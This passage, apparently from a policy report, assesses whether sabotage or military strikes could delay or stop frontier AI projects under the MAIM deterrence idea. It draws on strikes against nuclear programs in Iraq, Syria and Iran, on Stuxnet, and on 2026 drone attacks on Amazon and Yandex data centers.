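Neither fear of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. That is surprising, because leaders who called off strikes often gave these reasons. India considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant three times in the 1980s, twice under Indira Gandhi and once under Rajiv Gandhi. Indira Gandhi approved a plan, but India called off the raid at the last minute. Indian officials feared that the world would condemn them. One possible explanation for the finding is that the study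 groups attacks with plans that leaders dropped. The risk of retaliation or condemnation might not stop a frightened government from drawing up plans, but could still stop it from carrying them out.

Fuhrmann's survey, which runs to 2012, describes attacks on the programs of four countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. It also names six countries whose rivals seriously considered attacking their programs but didn't: China, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa. All six built nuclear weapons. Germany, Iraq and Syria never did, and Iran had not by the time of the survey.

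The programs that were attacked differed from the start from those that were not, so this is weaker evidence for attacking than it looks. Germany and Iraq also lost major wars, and Syria had a single reactor that it could not build without foreign help. China, which was not attacked, had several sites deep in its interior, and North Korea could have retaliated against South Korea. Attackers may have chosen the programs that were easiest to stop.

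### Two strikes the United States decided against

President John F. Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be the worst event of the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to describe his officials' search for a way to prevent one. In July 1963 Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's program or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested. Officials then discussed sending Taiwanese commandos by air, and the military planned a conventional bombing campaign.

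In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, completed a study of these options. He thought destroying all the targets from the air would take a great many flights, and that the United States might not have found every site. Success would "buy some time," perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. Johnson had already concluded that a nuclear-armed China would remain cautious, which made these risks harder to justify. According to the National Security Archive (2001), the United States finally decided against an unprovoked attack largely because officials worried about a confrontation with China.

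China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and had watched a suspected plutonium reactor at Baotou, but the bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. Johnson had thought that plant was unfinished and might never be completed. If commandos had destroyed only the Baotou site, the Lanzhou plant would have survived.

North Korea posed a similar choice in 1994, after inspectors found irregularities at its nuclear plants and it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. William Perry, then secretary of defense, later wrote that he and his colleagues had been prepared to risk a war to stop the program. A strike would probably have led to war in South Korea. Reiter quotes the American general Gary Luck's warning that if the United States copied the Osirak raid, the North Koreans "will be coming south." The United States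 and North Korea reached a deal that year instead, but it later collapsed, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

Restraint had different results in these two cases. China's bomb did not bring the disaster that Kennedy feared, and Johnson's forecast of a cautious China proved largely accurate. In North Korea, the United States avoided a war but gained only about 12 years before the first nuclear test.

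### Attacks on countries that already had the bomb

In Fuhrmann's survey, only Iraq attacked the nuclear program of a rival that already had nuclear weapons. It fired Scud missiles at Dimona during the 1991 war, but they landed nowhere near it. Other governments only discussed or planned such attacks. Some Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union seriously considered bombing Chinese nuclear sites during a border crisis in 1969. Libya wanted to hit Dimona in revenge for Osirak but found no partner.

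The Iraqi case is weak evidence of how a nuclear power would respond to a successful strike, because the missiles missed and Iraq was already losing a war. None of these cases is therefore a real precedent for an attack by the United States or China on one of the other's data centers.

### What carries over to AI

Israel had unusually good targets in 1981 and 2007. Each program depended on one visible building that was not yet working, relied on foreign suppliers, and had few other uses. A large data center is also easy to find, and an attacker could hit it before it was finished. But it can run many services besides a dangerous project, and a developer can copy its code and model weights to other sites. After a strike, the leading AI companies would still have the people and knowledge they needed to start again, so in that respect they are more like Iraq than Syria.

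Kreps and Fuhrmann found that successful strikes came long before the threat was imminent, when an attack is hardest to justify under international law. Strikes on AI projects would face the same problem. A data center would be easiest to stop while half-built, but nobody could yet show that its owner meant to do anything dangerous with it.

Osirak also suggests that an attack can increase the danger it was meant to remove. After an attack, a government with only moderate interest in superintelligence might decide that it needs one and build it in secret. Planners who assume that a strike either works or fails can easily overlook this risk.

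Reiter's argument against the Osirak raid is weaker for AI because it depends heavily on the inspectors and technicians who were already at the reactor and would probably have caught Iraq cheating. No international inspectors monitor AI data centers today, so bombing one would not end any inspections. If states agreed to inspections, as the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues proposes, bombing an inspected site could drive the work to places that inspectors never see, as it did in Iraq.

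## What did sabotage and bombing do to Iran's nuclear program?

Sabotage set Iran's nuclear program back by months at a time, and bombing in 2025 and 2026 wrecked the enrichment plants that outsiders knew were operating. Iran probably still has most of the uranium it had enriched close to weapons grade, but no inspector has seen it since June 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja likened MAIM to the American campaign against this program in September 2025, three months after the first bombing. The United States and Israel have since gone to war with Iran, the top rung of the escalation ladder.

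Iran has always described its program as peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organized weapons program until 2003, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The dispute since then has mostly been about enrichment, in which centrifuges spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power plants usually need uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, and bombs need about 90 percent.

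### Spies, a computer worm and assassins

Spying uncovered much of what Iran had hidden, though it did no damage itself. An exiled opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. Western intelligence agencies later found a second plant, Fordow, which Iran was building inside a mountain, and their governments announced it in 2009. In 2018 Israeli agents stole records of Iran's earlier weapons work from a warehouse in Tehran.

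The best-known act of sabotage was Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of the centrifuges at Natanz until some broke, while showing the operators normal readings. The usual estimate is that Iran lost about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 installed centrifuges. That is 11 percent, slightly more than the roughly 10 percent that broke down in an ordinary year.

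The number of working centrifuges in Iran recovered quickly. Inspectors counted about 4,900 enriching uranium in mid-2009, under 3,800 in early 2010, and about 4,800 by that November. Even so, Iran's output of low-enriched uranium grew during 2010. The counts don't reflect all the harm to the program, such as the time engineers spent hunting for faults that didn't exist.

The political scientist Jon Lindsay, in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), concludes that Stuxnet's effect was modest. He argues that an attack this complex takes the resources of a powerful state and is hard to carry out even with them. The need for secrecy also limited the damage, since a worm that broke everything at once would have been discovered. Lindsay thinks states find cyberattacks most attractive when deterrence is working, because they want to hurt a rival without provoking a war. The United States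 and China would be in that position under MAIM. If Stuxnet is a guide, though, the kind of attack they would be most willing to make may cause only a short delay.

Assassins killed four Iranian scientists between 2010 and 2012 and, in November 2020, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the weapons work before 2003. Iran blamed Israel. It is hard to tell how much these killings delayed the program. Fereydoon Abbasi, a physicist who survived a car bomb in November 2010, was running Iran's atomic energy organization three months later. Israel killed him in June 2025, along with at least a dozen other scientists. *Superintelligence Strategy* does not include killing researchers in its escalation ladder, but a government that copied the Iranian campaign would have to decide whether to do it.

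### From the 2015 agreement to 60 percent

Iran gave up far more uranium through negotiation than it lost to sabotage. Under a 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers, it shipped almost all of its enriched uranium abroad, limited enrichment to 3.67 percent and accepted closer inspections. Sabotage may have helped persuade Iran to negotiate, though economic sanctions probably did more. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018 and restored American sanctions, and Iran began exceeding the agreement's limits in 2019.

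Sabotage resumed in July 2020, when an explosion wrecked a hall at Natanz where Iran assembled centrifuges. Iran said it would build a replacement inside the nearby mountains. Days after Fakhrizadeh's death that November, the Iranian parliament passed a law that required enrichment to 20 percent and, unless sanctions were lifted, restrictions on inspections. In April 2021 another explosion cut the power at Natanz and damaged thousands of centrifuges. Two days later Iran announced that it would enrich to 60 percent, which President Hassan Rouhani presented as an answer to the attack.

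Iran's decision to enrich uranium to 60 percent after an attack on its centrifuges is the clearest sign that sabotage made the danger worse, because that uranium is now other governments' biggest worry. The evidence isn't conclusive, since Iran was negotiating over the 2015 agreement at the time and might have gone to 60 percent on another pretext to gain something to bargain with. Still, Iran's leaders chose to respond to the attack by making more dangerous material, and a government whose AI training run had been sabotaged could react similarly.

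By 13 June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). No other member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons has produced and accumulated uranium enriched to that level. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said it could be enough for as many as ten bombs. Most of the work of enrichment comes before 60 percent, so the last step to weapons grade is short. In May 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in probably less than a week, although turning it into a usable weapon would take longer.

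### What the strikes of June 2025 destroyed

Israel bombed Iran from 13 to 24 June 2025, and on 22 June American aircraft and missiles hit Fordow, Natanz and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. The IAEA judges that the attacks damaged an unfinished reactor and seven declared facilities that had held nuclear material. Thirteen other declared facilities were undamaged.

Early estimates of the damage varied widely, and some of them soon changed.

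| Who made the estimate | Damage or delay |
|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, in a report leaked within days | Sites damaged but not destroyed, a delay of a few months |
| Pentagon, July 2025 | A delay of one to two years |
| Israeli intelligence | Sites damaged, but the program not destroyed |
| Iran, at first | "Quite superficial" damage |
| Iran, later | "Significant and serious" damage |

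Later evidence favors the higher estimates of damage to the known plants. The Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank in Washington, found that the attacks had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and concluded that Iran had "no identifiable route" to weapons-grade uranium at those plants, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) also reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating.

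But Iran may have centrifuges elsewhere. Since February 2021, inspectors have not visited the workshops that make and assemble them, so the IAEA cannot say how many exist. Iran already has uranium enriched to 60 percent, so a hidden plant much smaller than Natanz could enrich it to weapons grade.

One such plant might already exist. On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. The bombing began on the morning of the planned visit, and inspectors have never seen the plant. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes the agency as saying it does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network that was among the targets. Iran told the agency in February 2026 that the plant had been attacked, but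 did not describe any damage.

The uranium seems to have survived better than the machines that enriched it. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported that the IAEA and Western governments believed most of it was intact. Much of it was in the tunnels at Isfahan before the strikes. In February 2026, the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic around the tunnel entrance and asked to inspect the site, but Iran refused. The vehicles may have been moving uranium, clearing rubble or doing something else.

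### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, two days after indirect talks between American and Iranian negotiators in Geneva. The campaign had begun with the sabotage of centrifuges, but these attacks targeted Iran's leaders and armed forces. The first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and, according to the Associated Press, hit Revolutionary Guard command posts, air defenses, missile launch sites and airfields.

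The nuclear damage that outsiders could see was small by comparison. From satellite images, the IAEA identified damaged entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy-water plant at Khondab. Iran also reported attacks on its Bushehr nuclear power station site, where a structure about 350 meters from the reactor was damaged. Shafaq News reported in June that three months of war had brought no major change in the agency's overall assessment of the program. This is weak evidence about how effective the strikes were, because the agency had seen almost nothing of the program except Bushehr.

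The war spread well beyond Iran's nuclear sites. It disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil route, and a global energy crisis followed. Iran struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf. The IAEA (2026) reported that a drone had damaged electrical equipment at a nuclear power station in the United Arab Emirates, and that the station then needed backup power from diesel generators.

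In June the two sides signed a memorandum to end the fighting, under which Iran would not develop nuclear weapons. American officials said it also required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press' *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). The two sides had 60 days to work out a full agreement but did not reach one. President Trump declared the ceasefire over in July, as CBS News' *U.S.-Iran Latest* reported. By October there was still no permanent ceasefire and the fighting had reached Yemen, according to *Iran’s enriched uranium re-emerges as point of contention in US talks* (2026), an Al Jazeera article republished by the Dominican Republic Post.

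The uranium was again one of the main obstacles in the talks. The United States wants it out of Iran, but Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's security council, said in October that not "even a particle" would leave and repeated this in November, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. On 21 November, webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled over the stockpile.

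### How the attacks affected inspection

Inspectors could measure Stuxnet's effect because they were counting Iran's centrifuges every few months, but nobody can measure the effect of the bombing that way. Just before the June 2025 strikes, inspectors had verified 432.9 of Iran's 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. A year later, the IAEA could give no information about the size, composition or location of any of Iran's enriched uranium.

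Iran had been restricting inspections for years before the bombing. In February 2021 it stopped applying an agreement that gave inspectors wider access, and it stopped telling them about new facilities at the planning stage. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) notes that by May 2025 the IAEA had lost track of parts of the program. Iran imposed these restrictions partly in response to the killing of Fakhrizadeh and partly because it wanted relief from sanctions.

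The bombing did much more harm to inspection. The IAEA pulled out its inspectors in June 2025 for their own safety. The next month Iran adopted a law that lets its security council withhold inspections until certain security conditions are met (Arms Control Association, *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*). In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on a way to resume inspections, and by November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025). Inspectors had still seen none of the bombed sites by February 2026, although Newsday reported that they had been to every undamaged site at least once except an unfinished power plant.

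Two events ended this partial recovery. On 20 November 2025 the agency's board demanded a full account of the uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. Then the war stopped inspections altogether. Inspectors have since returned only to Bushehr, in June and September 2026. That September the board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, the first such referral in 20 years, according to FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026). China and Russia voted against the referral and are not expected to support new penalties.

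Iran and Western governments blame each other for the inspectors' loss of access. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet PressTV, reports the Iranian envoy's complaint that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect. The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that no technical or safety problem now prevents inspectors from returning. Both sides are partly right, because the attacks drove the inspectors out and the Iranian government has chosen to keep them away from the bombed sites.

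Iran's stated reasons would matter to any country asked to open its data centers. In November 2026, it told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to bomb its nuclear facilities again. It also asked the agency to keep information about its program confidential, and complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for it. A government that expects to be bombed has an obvious reason to keep the location of its most valuable equipment secret. The reward also shows that escalation can lead back to espionage, its first step, since the United States still needed informants after the heaviest attacks.

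The attacks on Iran increased uncertainty between rivals, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja expect a clear escalation ladder to reduce it. Chatham House points out that without inspectors, governments have to negotiate from their own intelligence estimates rather than agreed facts. The sabotage standoff that Barnett and Scher describe depends on rivals being able to see each other's projects. An attack on an AI project might leave the attacker unable to see it just when they most needed to know what had survived.

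### Did sabotage postpone the bombing or lead to it?

American officials reportedly saw Stuxnet partly as a way to persuade Israel not to bomb Natanz, and Israel did not bomb it for another 15 years. In that time, the 2015 nuclear agreement removed most of Iran's enriched uranium. Supporters of covert action can fairly say that it helped keep the peace long enough for diplomacy to work, and that the agreement later failed because the United States withdrew.

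But sabotage also did not resolve the underlying dispute, and Iran adapted by moving work into mountains, which made further sabotage harder, and by enriching uranium to higher levels, which made the program more alarming. By 2025, anyone who wanted to stop the program by force had few options short of bombing. Bombing had also become less dangerous for Israel, which had badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah and destroyed much of Iran's air defense during 2024. If Lindsay is right that states prefer covert attacks when they fear retaliation, it makes sense that Israel bombed Iran once it had less to fear. Neither the United States nor China could weaken the other in this way before a strike, so they might stick to measures short of bombing for longer.

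Iran's record also weakens the claim by Hendrycks and Khoja that a state reveals its intentions when it hardens its AI project and refuses to negotiate. A state might put an enrichment plant inside a mountain because it wants a bomb, or because it fears an enemy will destroy a plant it considers legitimate. Sabotage gives a state reason to hide even a peaceful program, so the more a state has been attacked, the less others can infer about its aims from its defenses.

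The timing of the bombing also weakened any bargain the threats were meant to produce. Both campaigns began while the United States and Iran were negotiating. Iran had not accepted American terms either time, and its opponents may have thought it was stalling. But Iranian leaders now have good reason to doubt that conceding would spare them from attack.

### Years gained, and a stronger motive

The case for the strikes is that they delayed Iran's program. In May 2025 Iran was perhaps a week away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, and by the end of June it had lost its known means of producing it. If the Pentagon's two-year estimate was right, the delay would last until about the middle of 2027, and the war may have extended it. The leaked estimate of a few months now looks too low for the known plants, though Iran could have resumed enrichment somewhere inspectors cannot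 see. Iran also had no bomb after almost two decades of sabotage, but sabotage can't get all the credit, because American intelligence agencies still judged in March 2025 that Khamenei had not restarted the weapons program he suspended in 2003.

The case against the strikes is that they gave Iran a better reason to want a bomb. Its enemies have bombed it twice and killed its supreme leader, who had publicly declared nuclear weapons contrary to Islam. In October 2026 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, repeated his pledge to topple the Iranian government. North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, has suffered nothing similar. Iran's leaders could understandably think that a nuclear arsenal would have prevented all of these attacks, though it might not have.

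The attacks have not changed Iran's declared aims. In the June memorandum, it promised not to develop nuclear weapons, and in October a senior lawmaker again denied that it wanted them. It still claims a right to enrich uranium. Iran may be refusing to export its uranium stockpile because it plans to build a bomb, because it plans to trade the uranium for sanctions relief, or simply because it does not want to give in under attack.

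The destruction of Iran's centrifuges is documented, but the claim that its motive to build a weapon has grown is mostly inferred from its situation. Direct evidence of motive is scarce partly because of the attacks, since Iran would keep a decision to build a weapon secret and the inspectors best placed to detect it no longer have access. After the Osirak raid, inspectors did not learn how large Iraq's secret program was until Saddam had lost the 1991 war.

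## Could an attack stop an AI project, or only delay it?

A single attack would probably delay an AI project by a few days to about two years, depending on what it destroyed. To stop the project for good, the attacker would have to keep striking faster than the developer could recover, or convince the developer to give up. Some of the first wartime evidence comes from 2026, when Iran attacked Amazon's data centers in the Gulf and Ukraine attacked those of the Russian internet company Yandex, though neither attacker was trying to stop dangerous AI.

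### Why AI projects look easy to disable

Leading developers depend heavily on a few enormous sites, the largest of which can already draw more than a gigawatt for computing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* attributes the vulnerability of data centers to their size, fixed locations and interdependent systems. A data center has typically covered about 100,000 square feet, a little over two acres. The first plans for the Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) covered ten square miles, an area that would be very expensive to defend against air attack.

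An attacker can shut down a data center without destroying its chips, because the chips have to stop when power or cooling fails, and much of the equipment that provides both stands outdoors. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, points out that the fences and cameras companies put up to keep out spies and saboteurs on foot do nothing against drones. Hendrycks writes that security good enough to keep out a superpower's spies is many years away. An intruder who can copy a model may also be able to damage it.

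Replacing lost chips could be slow because few companies make them. A developer that lost 100,000 chips could not buy that many again within a week. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only ASML of the Netherlands sells the machines that print the chips' finest patterns.

A developer might also run short of resources other than chips. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) models how a country builds up its AI industry and how an adversary might hold it back. The industry needs chips, electricity, water, data and skilled staff, and each takes a different time to supply. A country with plenty of chips may still lack the power or water to run them, so it recovers only as fast as it can replace whatever is scarcest. The model is a causal diagram without numbers, so it can't be used to estimate how long recovery would take.

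### What the developer would still have

A training run is hard to ruin permanently. If a developer saves the model every few hours and keeps a copy in another building, a missile strike near the end of a three-month run destroys only a few hours of training. The developer also needs enough chips elsewhere to continue. Covert interference can set a run back further, because staff have to return to a copy saved before the interference began. But MIRI notes that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they could plausibly notice the problem long before the run ends.

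MIRI also doubts that a cyberattack designed to break hardware would break most of it. A developer may use several kinds of chips owned by several companies, and staff who spotted the attack could cut the power before it spread. Even Stuxnet, one of the most sophisticated cyberattacks known, broke only about 11 percent of the centrifuges at Natanz.

The table compares the main kinds of damage. The delays are rough judgments, because no government is known to have attacked a frontier training run.

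| What the attack damages | What recovery depends on | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| The training run | A clean saved copy, and how soon staff notice | Hours to weeks |
| Power or cooling | Repairs, or spare capacity at another site | Weeks to months |
| Chips and buildings | New chips and construction, or taking over another site | Months to about two years |
| Weights, code and data | Copies at other sites | Little, unless every copy is lost |

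Taking over another site may be the fastest way to recover. The 13 large American sites that Epoch AI studied held about 15 percent of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide, so destroying all of them would leave about 85 percent intact. Much of that serves customers or belongs to other companies and countries, but a determined government could requisition some of the capacity on its own territory.

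New sites also go up quickly. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that some gigawatt-scale data centers would take two years or less to build. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI said it had turned a disused factory in Memphis into a working cluster of 100,000 chips in 122 days.

A developer can also spread one training run over several sites, so that it can continue at a slower pace if one site is lost. The chips have to keep exchanging results, and connections between cities are slower than cables within a building, so the developer either loses some speed or uses methods that exchange results less often. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centers.

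Better training methods can also make up for lost chips. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly improvement in these methods. At that rate, a developer that lost half its chips could return to its old level in under eight months without replacing any.

If an attack set a developer back eight months, its rivals would keep improving during that time. The developer can therefore lose its lead even if the attack only postpones the AI it was building. For a rival that fears domination, ending that lead is a large part of the goal. A rival that mainly fears humans losing control of AI gains only time, which is valuable mainly if researchers use it to make AI safer.

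### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the UAE belonging to Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS. AWS said a nearby explosion damaged a third site, in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the attack damaged buildings and cut power, and fire suppression systems caused water damage in some places.

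AWS divides each region into zones with separate power and cooling, so the region keeps working if one zone fails. The UAE region had three zones and lost two at once. Several major banks and payment companies reported disruptions, as did the ride-hailing and delivery app Careem.

Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS ran American military work there. AWS declined to comment. An Air Force contractor said classified work stays in facilities inside the United States, though other military data might have been affected. Kahn reports that American forces were using Anthropic's AI model Claude, which runs on AWS, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran, but nobody has shown that the strikes interrupted this use.

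AWS told its customers to move their work to other regions, and by September it said that most had resumed operations there using backups or data they could still reach. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that AWS could not restore data stored only at two of the damaged facilities. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis* describes a wider loss, covering one zone in the UAE and every zone in Bahrain, and says recovery in the other two UAE zones was still unfinished. On either account, AWS had not restored everything after more than six months, but customers with copies elsewhere could keep working.

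The attack may also have affected the Stargate campus in the UAE, which Iran did not hit but has threatened. The plans for the campus are reportedly under review. But if investors decide that the Gulf is too dangerous, they can build in Texas instead.

### Yandex's data centers in Russia

Between 8 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's six data centers. The sites at Sasovo and Vladimir shut down completely, and the one at Kaluga lost several sections. Ukraine called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026).

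Yandex coped fairly well with the first strike. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* that the company moved work to its other sites and that its network's connectivity fell to about 70 percent of normal. Meduza adds that Yandex had rehearsed this by regularly shutting down one data center and shifting its load to the others. But it had not prepared to lose three, and after the third strike its cloud service went into emergency mode. One Russian analyst took this to mean that the company had run out of spare capacity. Payments, taxis, email and food deliveries failed across Russia, and users in several neighboring countries also had trouble. Some people with diabetes had difficulty using services that monitor their blood sugar.

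Most of this came back within three weeks. Search, maps, taxis and email were already returning on 11 October, according to Xinhua's *Russian IT giant Yandex resuming services following Ukrainian drone attacks* (2026). Yandex told RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, that the main functions of every service were working again by 29 October.

Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that the company recovered 97.16 percent of the data in its cloud. The rest, perhaps 100,000 terabytes, was lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and the customers had no backups on the platform. Yandex said that customers who used its backup tools lost nothing. On 2 December, the business newspaper Vedomosti reported that users could again access 99.99 percent of the files on Disk, Yandex's storage service.

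Replacing the hardware will take longer. The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026) cites one industry source who expected deliveries to take up to six months, and others who thought it nearly impossible to get many servers before the end of the year. Meanwhile, Yandex arranged for three rival cloud companies to take on affected customers more quickly.

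The most relevant case for AI is Ukraine's strikes on the sites that housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which train its language models. On 16 October, the Council on Foreign Relations expected the strikes to set back Russian AI because the machines use American chips that Russia cannot easily replace. Ten days later, Yandex said that all three were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (2026) reports that they were not yet back in operation.

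The strikes therefore probably interrupted Yandex's AI training for at least two weeks but, if the company is right, destroyed none of the machines used for the training. Yandex had a commercial reason to sound reassuring, and three days later it withdrew its revenue forecast for the year.

### Would a frontier project recover as well?

Backups should protect an AI project at least as well as they protected Amazon's and Yandex's customers. A developer that has spent heavily on training a model will keep copies of its weights in more than one place. A training run can also pause for a week, whereas a bank or taxi service has to work all the time.

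Moving the hardware would be much harder. Yandex could move its supercomputers because they were small by frontier standards and, according to a source quoted by Forbes Russia, did not depend on one another. The owner of a gigawatt site would have to find another gigawatt of power and cooling to run its chips elsewhere. Some companies might have that much spare capacity or be building it, but most would have to take it from paying customers.

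The length of the delay also depends on the developer's nationality. Export controls make it hard for Russia to replace American chips, and a Chinese developer would face some of the same trouble. An American developer could get new chips first if its government insisted. The same strike might therefore delay a Chinese project longer than an American one, which is a problem for a standoff that is supposed to restrain both countries equally.

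The attackers' methods and aims also limit what we can learn from these strikes. Iran and Ukraine used drones, but the United States or China could use missiles that do far more damage to a building. Neither Iran nor Ukraine tried to permanently stop one company's AI work. Within days of the last Yandex strike, for example, Ukraine hit an unfinished data center belonging to Russia's largest bank, though it still had not attacked three of Yandex's own sites. The strikes also don't test deterrence, because neither country offered to spare the company if it stopped developing AI.

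Both companies had planned for losing one site and ran into serious trouble when they lost several. To cripple an AI developer, an attacker would probably have to hit several sites within days of each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* places physical attacks near the top of its escalation ladder. Hitting several sites would be more provocative than hitting one, so the attacks most likely to succeed are also among the most likely to start a war.

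### Bunkers, air defenses and spare sites

Burying a data center would protect it from most of these attacks, but would delay the project by years. MAIM's proponents estimate that an underground site would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. If an ordinary gigawatt site takes two years, the underground version would take six to ten. If the computing capacity of the largest site keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about a hundredfold during even the shortest delay, four years. No industry can grow that fast for long, but even much slower growth would leave the developer far behind.

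Air defenses are quicker to install. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden administration, suggested after the Amazon strikes that companies expanding in the Middle East might need missile defense for their data centers. The Insider reports that Russian operators have begun buying anti-drone equipment and are strengthening the defenses around their outdoor machinery, and that they expect to pass the cost on to customers. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that AWS or its competitors can honestly promise their Gulf customers that such attacks will not happen again.

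Yandex is responding mainly by moving its cloud service to a growing number of separate locations around Russia, and it now turns on backups by default for new virtual machines, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* calls the new locations secret. After Israel bombed Osirak, Iraq similarly scattered its nuclear work among disguised buildings.

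Each of these measures makes the threat of an attack a weaker deterrent. In the earlier example, even the cautious builder stopped only if it saw more than a 40 percent chance that rivals would disable its project. If hardening lowers an attack's chance of success from 50 percent to 25 percent, a single rival can no longer deter the cautious builder, let alone the reckless one, even if both builders are certain it will attack. This is why *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states agree not to fortify their data centers.

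Hardening a site can also provoke the attack it is meant to prevent. A rival that sees a bunker under construction may conclude that the owner plans to build superintelligence inside it. The rival also knows that an attack will be less likely to succeed once the bunker is finished, so it has a reason to strike before then. The longer construction takes, the longer this incentive lasts.

The 2026 attacks make an agreement against hardening harder to reach, because any owner of a large data center can now point to Iran or Ukraine as a reason for protecting it. A bunker or missile battery is therefore weaker evidence of its owner's plans than it would have been a year earlier. A possible compromise would allow defenses that stop small drones but not a superpower's missiles. That would keep out terrorists and minor powers while leaving the site vulnerable to the states that MAIM relies on. A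 similar rule for dispersal would be harder to write, since a company with twenty modest sites may just be trying to keep its customers online.

### When delays add up

An attacker that can only delay a project may still be able to stop it by attacking repeatedly. Suppose a project needs a year of work and loses six months to each attack. With one attack a year it finishes in two years, and with two attacks a year it never finishes. But for each attack, the attacker has to find the project, get through defenses that have improved since the last attempt, and risk war.

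The only evidence about prolonged sabotage between AI powers comes from games. Abecassis, who helped draft MIRI's proposed treaty, describes the tabletop exercises Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027 in an essay for MIRI. In these exercises, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects covertly. Both sides slowed down but kept going. Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development.

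Abecassis calls this a limited sample and does not say how many games it includes. The result also depends on how much damage the organizers assumed each act of sabotage would do. If they underestimated the damage, the games would make AI projects look tougher than they are.

The players' decisions may be more informative than the damage. They continued their projects despite the sabotage, even though they could expect more of it. Rehman and his RAND colleagues predict this behavior when stopping voluntarily would be as bad for the players as being stopped. Real leaders might be more cautious, though, because nobody dies in a tabletop exercise.

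MIRI concludes that sabotage would probably delay AI but not stop it, and that states should therefore set their red lines earlier, for instance at making advanced chips or gathering them in large numbers. Earlier red lines would give states more time to try again if the first attack failed, though they would not make any one attack more effective. A six-month delay is much more useful when a project is three years from superintelligence than when an intelligence recursion has already begun. MIRI acknowledges that earlier red lines would also delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

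### When AI does the hacking

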